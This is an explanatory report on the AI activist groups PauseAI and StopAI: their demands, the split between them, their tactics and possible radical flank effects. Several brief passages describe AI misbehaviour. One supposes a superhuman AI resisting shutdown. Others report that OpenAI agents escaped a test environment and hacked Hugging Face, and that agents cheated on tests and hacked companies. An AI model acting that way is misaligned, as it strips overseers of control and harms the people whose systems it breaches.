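# PauseAI and StopAI: does a radical group help or harm a moderate one in AI activism?

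## What is a radical flank, and who are PauseAI and StopAI?

PauseAI and StopAI are activist groups that want to halt the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence. PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and campaigns, within the law, for an international pause. Two activists who had been involved in PauseAI founded StopAI in California in 2024. StopAI demands a permanent worldwide ban, and one of its organisers has gone to jail for blocking the doors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Outsiders easily confuse the groups because their names and concerns are similar.

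In April 2026 Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, flew to Washington for a peaceful demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress (Sharon Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Fortune, 2026). On 22 February 2025, StopAI protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue on a public sidewalk a few feet away, but they refused to move, according to trial evidence reported in CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026).

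The padlock could make Elmore's meetings easier or harder. A congressional aide who has read about it may find PauseAI US sensible by comparison and give Elmore more time, or may decide that all of these activists are the same and give her less. The padlock may also change nothing, because the aide has never heard of StopAI.

### Radical flanks and their effects

Social-movement researchers call a group in StopAI's position a radical flank, meaning the part of a movement whose goals or tactics are more extreme than those of its other groups. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, add that the flank must be a discrete group and that the difference must be perceptible. A positive radical flank effect is a gain in support, attention, access or policy that moderate groups get because the radical group exists. A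 negative radical flank effect is a loss that moderate groups suffer because people associate them with the radicals.

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in his work on the American civil rights movement, where he argued that the rise of more militant groups had brought moderate organisations more outside money. But Mary Nell Morgan pointed out in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990) that 46 percent of his income figures were estimates or missing.

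Simpson and colleagues link the two effects to two long-studied habits of judgement. In a contrast effect, the moderate group looks milder when people compare it with the radical one. In an assimilation effect, people's dislike of the radical group spreads to the whole movement. Both effects require people to know of both groups and see them as parts of one movement.

Moderates and their opponents can both influence how closely the public associates moderates with radicals. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) cite research on the Texas women's movement, in which moderates gained openings with political elites by publicly distancing themselves from radicals. PauseAI US has similarly distanced itself from StopAI, stating that it has not worked with the group since StopAI's founding. A movement's opponents, by contrast, have an incentive to link the moderates to the radicals as closely as they can.

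Public dislike of StopAI is a negative radical flank effect only if it also hurts PauseAI or the case for regulation. If PauseAI grows while StopAI is in the news, the growth may have another cause. Simpson and colleagues also warn that causation can run backwards, because radicals sometimes escalate to win back some of the public attention a moderate group is already getting.

### Radical goals and radical tactics

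A group can be radical in its goals, by asking for more than others ask, or in its tactics, by using methods that others reject. It can be radical in one way and not the other. Activists could padlock a company's door to demand something as small as a safety report. PauseAI asks for something much larger, a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development, but it uses the ordinary methods of protesting, emailing politicians and meeting with them.

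StopAI is radical in both its agenda and its tactics. It wants a permanent stop, while PauseAI wants a conditional pause. StopAI's best-known tactic is civil disobedience, in which activists break the law openly and nonviolently for a cause and accept arrest. The distinction between agenda and tactics matters because Simpson and colleagues found in experiments that a radical flank's tactics changed how people saw the moderates far more than its agenda did.

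"Radical" is also a relative word. Haines stressed that white Americans once regarded the NAACP, the mainstream of the later civil rights movement, as radical. An engineer at OpenAI may well see PauseAI as extreme, while a StopAI organiser may see it as timid.

### Why both groups fear AGI and superintelligence

Both groups object to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds them. Neither yet exists in any agreed form. The groups worry mainly because developers cannot yet guarantee that an AI system will pursue what people want. While the system is weaker than its operators, they can correct it or switch it off. A system that outperformed them at planning, persuasion and computer security might prevent that, because being switched off would stop it from reaching its goal.

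Farahn Morgan's (2026) article on StopAI retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a powerful AI told to maximise the number of paperclips does so even when that means eliminating people. The argument doesn't require the AI to be malicious or, as StopAI's co-founder Guido Reichstadter told Morgan, conscious.

Competition makes the worry more urgent for both groups. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* argues that companies and countries each stand to gain so much from being first that none will slow down alone. PauseAI therefore wants an international pause and expects little from a local one. StopAI's proposed ban is also international.

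Experts disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is and what form it would take, and some worry more about people misusing powerful AI to wage war or spread disease. The fear extends beyond activists. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

None of this amounts to opposing all AI. After the newsletter Transformer published *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* in November 2025, PauseAI supporters objected to the label "anti-AI", and Transformer added a note that not all of the groups oppose every form of AI.

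### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group held its first protest that month outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It took its name from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had published that March. The letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. PauseAI has since dropped the six-month term and wants the pause to last until developers know how to proceed safely and under democratic control. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman.

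PauseAI is a network of national and local organisations coordinated by an international body, PauseAI Global. Meindertsma led PauseAI Global at first, and Maxime Fournes, a mathematician and deep learning engineer, is now its chief executive. Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher, leads the British branch, Pause AI UK. He was studying for a doctorate at Oxford when Transformer profiled the groups.

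PauseAI US is separate from the international PauseAI. The two have the same aim and both refuse to break the law, but each is responsible for its own staff and events. Elmore, the founder and executive director of PauseAI US, holds a Harvard doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare at a think tank. Elmore lives in Berkeley, and StopAI also operates in the San Francisco Bay Area, so any flank effect should show up first in PauseAI US.

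By October 2026 the confederation covered 17 countries, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a repost of a newspaper report. The number of new volunteers doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It reached 681 in the week in September when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

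Signing up takes little effort, and the figures don't show how many people stayed. Street turnout is smaller, but it is more reliable evidence. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported hundreds of people at a march that Pause AI UK held some time after the Hugging Face incident.

### StopAI

Sam Kirchner and Reichstadter met through PauseAI and founded StopAI in 2024, after PauseAI's leaders refused to let them organise illegal protests. Reichstadter had already held a two-week hunger strike in Miami over climate policy in 2022, and he had spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

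StopAI is small. In June 2026, Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* described it as a loosely organised group from the East Bay, the area around Oakland and Berkeley, and counted about 20 people at its rally outside San Francisco's City Hall. The article also said StopAI had struggled to gain traction in the city even as public anger about data centres grew. A few dramatic episodes have brought the group far more press coverage than its size would suggest. In November 2025, someone from the public defender's office walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre and served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena to testify at the protesters' trial.

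Neither founder is still in StopAI. The group said in April 2026 that it had removed both men the year before, while Farahn Morgan reports that Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes. That autumn, members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko. In November, Kirchner hit Hall during an argument over money and the group's direction, and StopAI expelled Kirchner. Kirchner then disappeared and was still missing as of July 2026.

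Five co-leaders, including Valerie Sizemore, were running StopAI by the spring of 2026. Wynd Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old former professor at City College of San Francisco who went to jail over the padlocked door, sits on its leadership council. Under these leaders, StopAI has broadened its message from extinction to include surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs. Kaufmyn said in June that the group had begun to shift its focus from the companies to the legislators in City Hall. If that lasts, StopAI's methods will become more like PauseAI's, leaving less of a contrast for PauseAI to benefit from.

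Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, one of the best-known episodes, began on 1 September 2025. By Morgan's account he had already left StopAI, but Gazetteer SF still described the strike as the act of a StopAI member. A flank effect probably depends more on whom the public believes to be a member than on who formally is one.

Other groups also have confusing names or use direct action. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, founded Stop the AI Race, a separate campaign that calls for a pause and a treaty. StopAI members joined its San Francisco protest in March 2026. In Britain, Pull the Plug started in January 2026, has about 300 members and disrupts industry events. A Londoner who associates PauseAI with hecklers may therefore be thinking of Pull the Plug and may never have heard of StopAI.

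### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a six-month pause.
- May 2023: Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, and the group held its first protest in Brussels.
- 2024: Kirchner and Reichstadter founded StopAI.
- 22 February 2025: StopAI protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters.
- August 2025: Reichstadter left StopAI, by Farahn Morgan's account.
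- 1 September 2025: Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic; Trazzi started his own outside Google DeepMind in London days later.
- November 2025: Altman received the subpoena on stage.
- November 2025: StopAI expelled Kirchner and warned police that he might be dangerous, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices.
- December 2025: Reichstadter went to jail, accused of defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.
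- February 2026: More than 300 people marched in London from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta.
- 10 April 2026: An attacker tried to firebomb Altman's home; PauseAI and StopAI condemned the violence and said that the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, had never been a member of either group.
- June 2026: A jury convicted Kaufmyn on four misdemeanour counts over the February 2025 blockade; the judge dismissed one count and sentenced her to 14 days.
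- July 2026: OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and PauseAI's sign-ups began to climb.
- August 2026: Kaufmyn went to jail, the first person to do so for an anti-AI protest according to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026).
- September 2026: PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin after Coxon's resignation.
- 17 September 2026: Dozens of people joined a Stop the AI Race march from OpenAI to Anthropic and City Hall, as reported in Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026).

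## What does each group demand, and is PauseAI the moderate one?

StopAI demands a permanent ban and PauseAI a conditional pause. Both demands go far beyond current AI laws, which mostly let companies keep building as long as they publish safety plans and report serious accidents. PauseAI's position falls between StopAI's and the law, so whether it looks moderate depends on which one people compare it with.

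### StopAI's permanent ban

In a written proposal from around the start of 2025, StopAI demands that governments shut down all work on general-purpose AI models, destroy existing ones and never allow new ones. It counts a model as general-purpose if it is at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. StopAI chose that threshold because such a model can learn tasks nobody programmed it to do, and the group fears this could lead to AI that does AI research and improves itself.

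StopAI pairs this definition with a limit on computing power. Developers measure the work of training a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-4 took about 10^25 FLOP. StopAI wants governments to immediately destroy every neural network whose training took more than that. Better algorithms will let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, so StopAI also wants a much lower cap of 10^12 FLOP.

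The lower cap is ten trillion times smaller, and it seems to rest on a mistake. StopAI compares it with the 80 teraFLOPS of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but that figure is a speed in operations per second, while a training cap is a total number of operations. An ordinary laptop can perform 10^12 operations in seconds. Training AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, took several hundred thousand times more. Read literally, the cap would outlaw almost every neural network in use, including those that help doctors read scans. StopAI accepts some of this disruption. It wants governments to phase out the systems above the cap, preferably quickly, because "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction".

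The proposal also covers harms unrelated to extinction. StopAI wants to ban all AI-generated images, video, audio and text, and to destroy any that already exist. It would let members of a profession vote to keep an AI tool out of their work, and have governments track computer hardware the way they track supplies for nuclear weapons. On whether it wants to ban all AI, StopAI answers "Not necessarily" and says it would ban whatever it must to keep humanity alive.

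StopAI wants a new US federal agency to protect Americans from AI. Its members could not profit from AI and would need expert knowledge of it. They would also have to believe that nobody can ever solve the problem of controlling AGI, which StopAI calls the most important qualification. A member who came to think control was possible would presumably no longer qualify, so the agency would have no way to reconsider the ban if the evidence changed.

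StopAI has slightly changed how it describes what it wants to ban. Its proposal and a July 2025 press release both target smarter-than-human AI, "also known as Artificial General Intelligence". By February 2026, when Morgan wrote about the group, it wanted a binding international ban on both AGI and superintelligence. The change makes little practical difference, because StopAI had always argued that AGI would quickly become superintelligence, and its working threshold of GPT-4 is lower than either.

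The new wording brings StopAI closer to a much better-known appeal. In October 2025 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and others called for a prohibition on superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). They would lift the ban once there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely, but StopAI would keep it even then.

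### How StopAI hopes to win

StopAI plans to win through mass participation. It relies on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, which it summarises as showing that peaceful movements very often succeed once 3.5 percent of a country's population takes an active part. In the United States that would be about 12 million people. StopAI describes the finding as about overthrowing tyrannical governments, and banning a technology is a different goal. The group answers that the US government is tyrannical because it refuses to protect people from AI, and adds that it cites the 3.5 percent only to show the power of peaceful protest. Once it has won in the United States, StopAI hopes to help people in China and Russia resist their own governments.

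Elsewhere in the proposal, StopAI claims that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading the entrances of AI offices and data centres. Its example is Just Stop Oil, the British climate group, whose blockades it credits with ending new oil and gas licences in the UK. But the Labour Party had put that policy in its manifesto and then won a general election, so the blockades were at most one cause among several. Barricades may also put people off, which would make it harder for StopAI to recruit the 12 million its other plan needs.

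### The claim that extinction is over 99 percent likely

In an October 2024 press release announcing a sit-in at OpenAI's gate, StopAI put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction above 99 percent. It reasoned that nobody can prove, by experiment or mathematics, that an AGI will never want something that leads to our extinction. A StopAI organiser posted the press release to a forum with a commentary, *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), and admitted that this was "a reasoning leap". A lack of proof that AGI is safe does not make extinction 99 percent likely.

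The organiser's longer argument was that an AGI would make extinction almost certain over a long enough period, whatever goals it started with. In this argument, the AGI would run for a very long time and manage more and more of the world around it. Complex machines fail in ways that engineers do not foresee, and the organiser holds that no control system could catch enough of those failures. Machines also do well in conditions that would kill people, such as extreme temperatures. The components that secured such conditions would last longer and multiply, much as in natural selection.

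Readers who wanted the protest to succeed objected strongly to the figure. One wrote that people would dismiss StopAI as cranks once they noticed that only a fringe minority of those worried about AI believed the figure. Another replied that climate groups had also gone beyond the scientific evidence without suffering much for it. StopAI also had to correct its claim that AI experts put the risk at 14 to 30 percent. The range combined an average from one survey with a median from a smaller one, and the organiser conceded the mistake.

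Commenters also objected to the reasoning. One pointed out that small risks add up to near-certainty only if they do not shrink over time, and a capable AI would have good reason to make its failures rarer. It could, for example, split into several independent agents that could contain any one that went wrong. Another observed that failures in semiconductor factories do not build up to the point of killing all the workers, because people and machines notice errors and fix them. The organiser answered that factories stay safe partly because they need living workers, while an AGI that ran the whole economy would not need any. That reply explains why an AGI might not care about human safety, but it does not show that the probability is above 99 percent.

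One sympathiser argued that the figure would force StopAI's natural supporters in PauseAI to say that they broadly agreed with StopAI but did not think extinction was certain. PauseAI's members would then have to spend some of their time distancing themselves from a number they had never used.

The StopAI organiser also argues, without relying on the 99 percent figure, that nobody should build AGI until they can show that the risk is very small. This precautionary argument supports a pause just as well as a ban. StopAI needs something like the 99 percent claim to argue for a *permanent* ban, because the claim implies that more time and research could never make AGI safe. So the main disagreement about goals between StopAI and PauseAI is whether anyone could ever learn to control AGI.

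### PauseAI's conditional pause

PauseAI leaves that question open. In its October 2024 proposal, it says that aligning AI with human intentions may be impossible, in which case governments should never allow such systems to be trained. Otherwise the pause would end once developers could guarantee safety and there was strong democratic control over what they built. PauseAI thinks superintelligence is too powerful for any single company or country to control. A critic on one forum objected that PauseAI has no realistic way to lift the pause and therefore wants to stop AI indefinitely. That is unfair to PauseAI's intentions, but nobody knows how long the pause would last in practice.

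PauseAI's revised proposal of February 2025 would pause the training of any general AI system that has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or seems likely to score above 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. GPT-4 scored about 86 percent, so PauseAI and StopAI set their limits at roughly the same model. StopAI would destroy the models above that limit. PauseAI does not ask for that, but it would stop developers from training more of them unless they could guarantee safety. Narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would stay legal.

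PauseAI wants a treaty to set up an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. New model releases would need the agency's approval, as would training runs above a certain size. PauseAI gives a billion parameters as an example, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was larger than that. To catch violations, PauseAI proposes inspecting data centres and chip factories, tracking chips and energy use, and rewarding whistleblowers.

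In 2024 PauseAI wanted every member state of the United Nations to sign the treaty. By February 2025 it had concluded that the international AI safety summits were producing nothing binding and that ordinary treaties take too long. It now wanted a fast process that included the United States and China and that no single country could veto. PauseAI's proposal of April 2026 adds a safeguard that would let a large enough coalition of countries block the release of a superhuman AI system, even a safe one, or object to the instructions or values its developers gave it.

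PauseAI's long-term proposals are less well known and go further. The group expects people will eventually be able to train dangerous models for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on home computers. It therefore wants governments to consider limiting the publication of more efficient training methods and slowing the improvement of computer hardware. These measures would restrict scientists and chipmakers who have nothing to do with AGI, and few politicians would call them moderate.

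PauseAI's charter of March 2026 has a gentler tone. In it, PauseAI says that it is not anti-technology and does not want AI development to stop permanently. It wants a pause "until binding international safety standards are in place". This condition is easier to meet than the proposal's, because governments could agree on standards years before anyone could guarantee that a superintelligence was safe. The two documents leave it unclear which condition PauseAI means to set.

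### How PauseAI hopes to win

PauseAI sees two routes to a pause. One is a treaty, and it cites the bans on blinding laser weapons and ozone-depleting CFCs as precedents. The other is through the companies that supply AI chips. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips that developers use for training, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs. PauseAI argues that the whole industry would have to stop if any one of the three stopped, so it wants to lobby those companies and the governments with power over them.

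In a mid-2026 post, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI leaders da Rui and Fournes argue that policy experts already give politicians good reasons to act, but few voters are pressing politicians to do so. At a conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. PauseAI hopes to supply that support with letters, protests and local groups, and it leaves most policy drafting to others.

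StopAI is counting on millions of active protesters, while PauseAI needs far fewer people, only enough constituents writing in that politicians who already agree with it feel safe saying so. Da Rui and Fournes also say they would give up the pause for a better way to prevent a catastrophe, which is their real aim.

Their post does not represent PauseAI US, but the two organisations asked for the same thing, at least at first. In a September 2024 document, PauseAI US referred readers to the international group's proposal.

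### What current laws require

California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law protects employees who report dangers, but it does not require an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on developers from January 2027 and gives them less time to report an incident.

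The European Union's AI Act has stronger enforcement. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the market. The Act also bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but it does not stop anyone from training a more powerful model.

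On 3 September 2026, the sponsors of what they called the three strongest state AI safety laws responded to reports that AI agents had cheated on tests and hacked real companies. They called this behaviour a warning shot in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). They share some of PauseAI's concerns, but the laws they have passed require much less than PauseAI demands.

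| | StopAI | PauseAI | Laws in California, New York and the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main demand | Permanent worldwide ban on AGI and superintelligence | International pause on training the most powerful general AI | Safety plans or testing, and incident reports |
| Threshold | As capable as GPT-4, or 10^25 FLOP, falling to 10^12 | 10^12 parameters, 10^25 FLOP, or over 86% on MMLU | 10^26 FLOP in California and New York, 10^25 in the EU |
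| When it ends | Never | When developers can guarantee safety and there is democratic control | No halt to end |
| Who acts | Governments, starting with the US | An international agency under a treaty | State regulators and the European Commission |
| Existing models | Destroy those above the threshold | No demand to destroy them | Stay on the market unless regulators intervene |
| AI that stays legal | Whatever does not threaten humanity; no AI-generated media | Narrow AI, and general AI below the threshold | Nearly all |

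Both groups' proposals and the EU's law use a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If a company wanted to train a model just above it, StopAI would ban the model and PauseAI would make the company wait until it could guarantee safety. The EU would let the company go ahead but require it to test the model and report accidents.

### Is PauseAI moderate?

PauseAI's tactics are lawful and moderate, but its goals are less so, because no law in force anywhere stops a company from training a more powerful model. In a forum discussion, an animal welfare researcher who had joined AI protests called PauseAI moderate in tactics "if not demands".

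Some policy organisations ask for less than PauseAI. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty under which countries would pause only if AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. An earlier post, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, said that PauseAI's proposal had "gone further" and that many people found it politically unpalatable. The two proposals differ mainly in the burden of proof, since PauseAI's would stop development until developers can guarantee that there is no unacceptable danger.

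Some policy researchers propose restricting AI companies roughly as much as PauseAI does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a detailed research proposal, outlines a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and outlaw some AI research, while letting people keep using today's safe applications.

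Public opinion may be closer to PauseAI than the law is. In a US poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the October 2025 statement, 64 percent said that developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73 percent supported robust regulation, according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. But the institute campaigns on the issue and funds PauseAI, and respondents give up nothing by supporting a delay in a poll. The question was also about superintelligence, whereas PauseAI would halt the training of any general model beyond roughly GPT-4's level, including many that do ordinary office work. I think the poll shows that the idea of waiting is popular, but not that people would support PauseAI's thresholds.

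### Critics inside AI safety

Some of PauseAI's sharpest critics share its fears. In 2024 one of them argued on a forum that PauseAI was harming AI safety by associating it with activism. He said the public increasingly sees activists as people who block roads, damage works of art and lie about their opponents. He acknowledged that PauseAI does none of these things and called its members good and thoughtful. But he thought its slogans and protests would make people distrust AI safety in general, and that donors should fund almost anything else.

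This claim describes a negative radical flank effect, with PauseAI as the radical group and the researchers and policy organisations as the moderates. The critic offered no evidence that anyone had turned against AI safety because of PauseAI. One reader replied that the claim would matter a great deal if true, but that the post was too shallow to change their mind. The post is still useful evidence of how some insiders feel about protest, whatever effect protest has on the public.

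In a later debate, someone asked why people who want to slow AI down do not all publicly support PauseAI. The answers varied:

- Several people objected to the details. One said that a model with a billion parameters is small enough for him to train himself, and that many models already score above 86 percent on MMLU without doing any harm.
- Some thought the demand would cost AI safety influence. A participant said that campaigners had done better by asking for basic reporting and transparency, which are hard to argue against, and that demanding a pause gets people thrown out of the room.
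- Others feared that a pause would backfire if only one country or one careful company stopped, or if governments moved the research into secret military projects.
- One supporter admitted to feeling silly about backing PauseAI, because writing policy reports feels high-status and protesting does not.

The objection about influence matters most here, because it predicts that PauseAI hurts the people asking for modest laws. An opponent of a transparency bill could point to its sponsors' allies in PauseAI and claim that the bill is the first step towards shutting down the industry. But another participant thought PauseAI helps by widening the range of policies people are willing to discuss (the Overton window). A transparency law may look mild to a company that has just heard a demand for a global halt, though neither participant had measured the effect.

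The critics also disagreed about PauseAI's style. One called it juvenile for protesters to chant that OpenAI "sucks" and that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was reckless. Another found the chant tame compared with the signs at other protests. The word "radical" covers a wide range of behavior in these arguments. Some AI researchers find even standing outside an office with a placard embarrassing, while most of the public would see nothing unusual in it.

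PauseAI's leaders reject the idea that they are the radicals. Da Rui and Fournes borrow a scheme from the activist Bill Moyer, who held that successful movements need people in four roles. Citizens understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal, reformers work inside institutions, rebels force the issue onto the agenda from outside, and change agents organise the public. Da Rui and Fournes see PauseAI as the change agent and policy organisations such as ControlAI as the reformers. They admit that most people probably see PauseAI as the rebel because it holds protests, but say the protests are meant to show how many ordinary people care.

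They also answer the objection that a pause is unachievable. They argue that nobody tries to stop the race partly because people believe nobody can, and that an organised public would help any serious safety law, including one much weaker than a pause. The second point is their best reply to people who prefer to ask for transparency. It would be stronger if PauseAI could name a weaker law that passed because of its campaigning.

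Da Rui and Fournes welcome some radical activists, writing that they stretch the Overton window and that all the roles need each other. In the same post, they refuse to ally with anyone they expect to foster violence or use tactics that undermine PauseAI's aims, and they warn that being associated with violence could be catastrophic for the movement. They do not name StopAI. In effect, they hope for a positive radical flank effect while preparing for a negative one. The two groups split because of the same concern about tactics.

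PauseAI is moderate compared with StopAI but radical compared with policy organisations such as the Existential Risk Observatory. It differs from StopAI most visibly in tactics, since only StopAI breaks the law, and from the policy organisations mostly in goals. If Simpson and colleagues' finding that tactics matter more than goals also holds for AI, StopAI should change PauseAI's reputation more than PauseAI changes the policy organisations' reputation, unless politicians come to share the 2024 critic's view that protest itself is off-putting.

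## Why did StopAI split from PauseAI, and what does each say of the other?

StopAI split from PauseAI over illegal protest, and neither side seems to dispute that. But most of the details come from Holly Elmore and PauseAI US, who benefit from making the split look early and complete.

### From "No AGI" to StopAI

Before co-founding StopAI, Sam Kirchner ran social media accounts and organised protests under the name "No AGI". On 12 February 2024 he worked with PauseAI US on a protest outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. PauseAI US acknowledged this in a November 2025 statement, posted on an online forum alongside WIRED's report of a threat against OpenAI's staff, and said that it had done most of the organising and that the protest had followed its rules. The international PauseAI has listed a gathering outside OpenAI that month among its milestones, so Kirchner probably helped organise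 an event that PauseAI counts as an achievement.

The falling-out probably came between that protest and the founding of StopAI later in the year. According to PauseAI US, its leaders refused to let Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter take illegal direct action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors and obstructing people trying to leave. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. PauseAI US gave the example of the doors nine months after StopAI protesters had padlocked OpenAI's entrance, so it may partly reflect hindsight. Still, StopAI's founders did go on to use the tactics that PauseAI forbids.

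*Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026), which draws on an interview with Reichstadter, comes closest to the founders' own version. In it, he and Kirchner found that they both believed in civil resistance and started a group that would allow it. This version doesn't include an expulsion, but it is compatible with Elmore's account, since the two could have decided to leave at about the time she told them to go. Neither founder seems to have published a first-hand account of the expulsion, and Kirchner disappeared in November 2025, so the claim that Elmore expelled them rests on her word.

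Reichstadter had settled on this kind of protest well before StopAI. In a video from the Washington bridge he occupied in 2022, he said civil resistance was the fastest way to radical change. StopAI's organisers also drew on Gene Sharp's 1973 book *The Methods of Nonviolent Action*, whose tactics include sit-ins, obstruction and deliberately going to jail. Both groups call themselves nonviolent, but PauseAI counts even damage to property as violence and also promises to obey the law. StopAI's founders thought protest within those limits was too weak.

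Kirchner was not especially hostile to PauseAI in public. WIRED quoted a 2024 StopAI press release in which an organiser said that people in tech might see PauseAI as radical but the general public would not, "and neither is stopping AGI development altogether". WIRED did not name the organiser, but StopAI's statement on the same incident shows that it was Kirchner. He was defending both groups as ordinary, and did not see StopAI as a radical flank, at least in its goals.

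### How PauseAI marks the boundary

PauseAI US requires its volunteers to sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and follow the law. At its protests, organisers check the signs and reject any with a word or image that could suggest violence even by accident, such as a picture of blood. They ban exaggerated or figurative language that someone could take as a threat. They also consult the authorities and the building's security staff, and assign one volunteer to keep the crowd from obstructing the sidewalk. A protester who sat down in front of a company's door would break several of these rules.

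Elmore told Goldman that she vets volunteers and tightly controls the group's messages so that people won't associate it with extreme views. Vetting and message control therefore protect PauseAI US's reputation as well as the people it protests against. Even so, Elmore admitted in a forum post, *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, that she had wrongly described a protest that included a demand about military work. She was handling the media almost alone at the time, and she resolved to have her first employee check everything the group sent out. A critic thought she should have done more to correct the error, and she was hurt by what she read as an accusation of lying.

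The international PauseAI relies more on its control of the brand. Its national chapters use the PauseAI name under a licence that the central organisation can revoke, and every member signs a code of conduct. Local groups pass requests from regional media to their national team, and national teams pass important ones to PauseAI's communications director. PauseAI also plans to own the web domains and social media accounts that chapters use, so it could take them back from a chapter that broke away. It built most of this system after its leadership changed in December 2025, more than a year after StopAI's founders left.

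Da Rui and Fournes explain the reasoning in a table of ways the movement could fail. In one, a violent or illegal faction attaches itself to PauseAI and destroys its legitimacy. This scenario includes sabotage by people who only pretend to be supporters. They propose to dissociate from such people publicly and quickly. They list a separate danger that the public will see PauseAI as opposed to technology in general, which they expect would take a long time to undo.

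These measures only work on people who want to belong to PauseAI. A code of conduct and a brand licence can't stop someone from leaving and starting another group with a similar name.

### The dispute over the name

Elmore has complained that StopAI's founders "did us dirty by basically stealing our name" after she expelled them. She wrote this in an online argument about whether PauseAI was worth supporting. Another participant had blamed PauseAI for a protester who interrupted a talk at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker a murderer. The participant then checked with a friend, learned that StopAI was responsible, apologised and edited the comment.

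In this small but clear example of assimilation, someone thought less of PauseAI for a while because of something StopAI had done. The person was discussing AI safety on a specialist forum and had a friend who knew the facts, but still confused the two groups. A newspaper reader or a congressional aide would probably find it harder to tell them apart and be less likely to hear a correction.

It is much less certain whether StopAI meant to borrow the name. Kirchner's earlier label, "No AGI", did not resemble "PauseAI" as the new one does. But "Stop AI" is also the obvious name for a group with that aim, and the founders may have chosen it for that reason alone. StopAI does not seem to have answered the complaint. The closest it came was the last line of its November 2025 statement about Kirchner, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." That sounds like a dig at PauseAI, though it could be simple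 defiance. One forum reader thought the line very inappropriate on a day when people feared for their safety.

### StopAI against the AI safety establishment

StopAI has directed its harshest criticism within the movement at the researchers, funders and writers who have worked on AI risk for years, rather than at PauseAI. Many of these people are connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and funds much AI safety work.

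Transformer describes two disruptions in 2025. In February a StopAI protester climbed on stage at the Effective Altruism Global conference while Neil Buddy Shah was speaking, called him a murderer and insulted the audience. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity, and chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help hold the company to its public mission. In April a protester began shouting at an event with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent modern deep learning and now warns that AI could cause human extinction.

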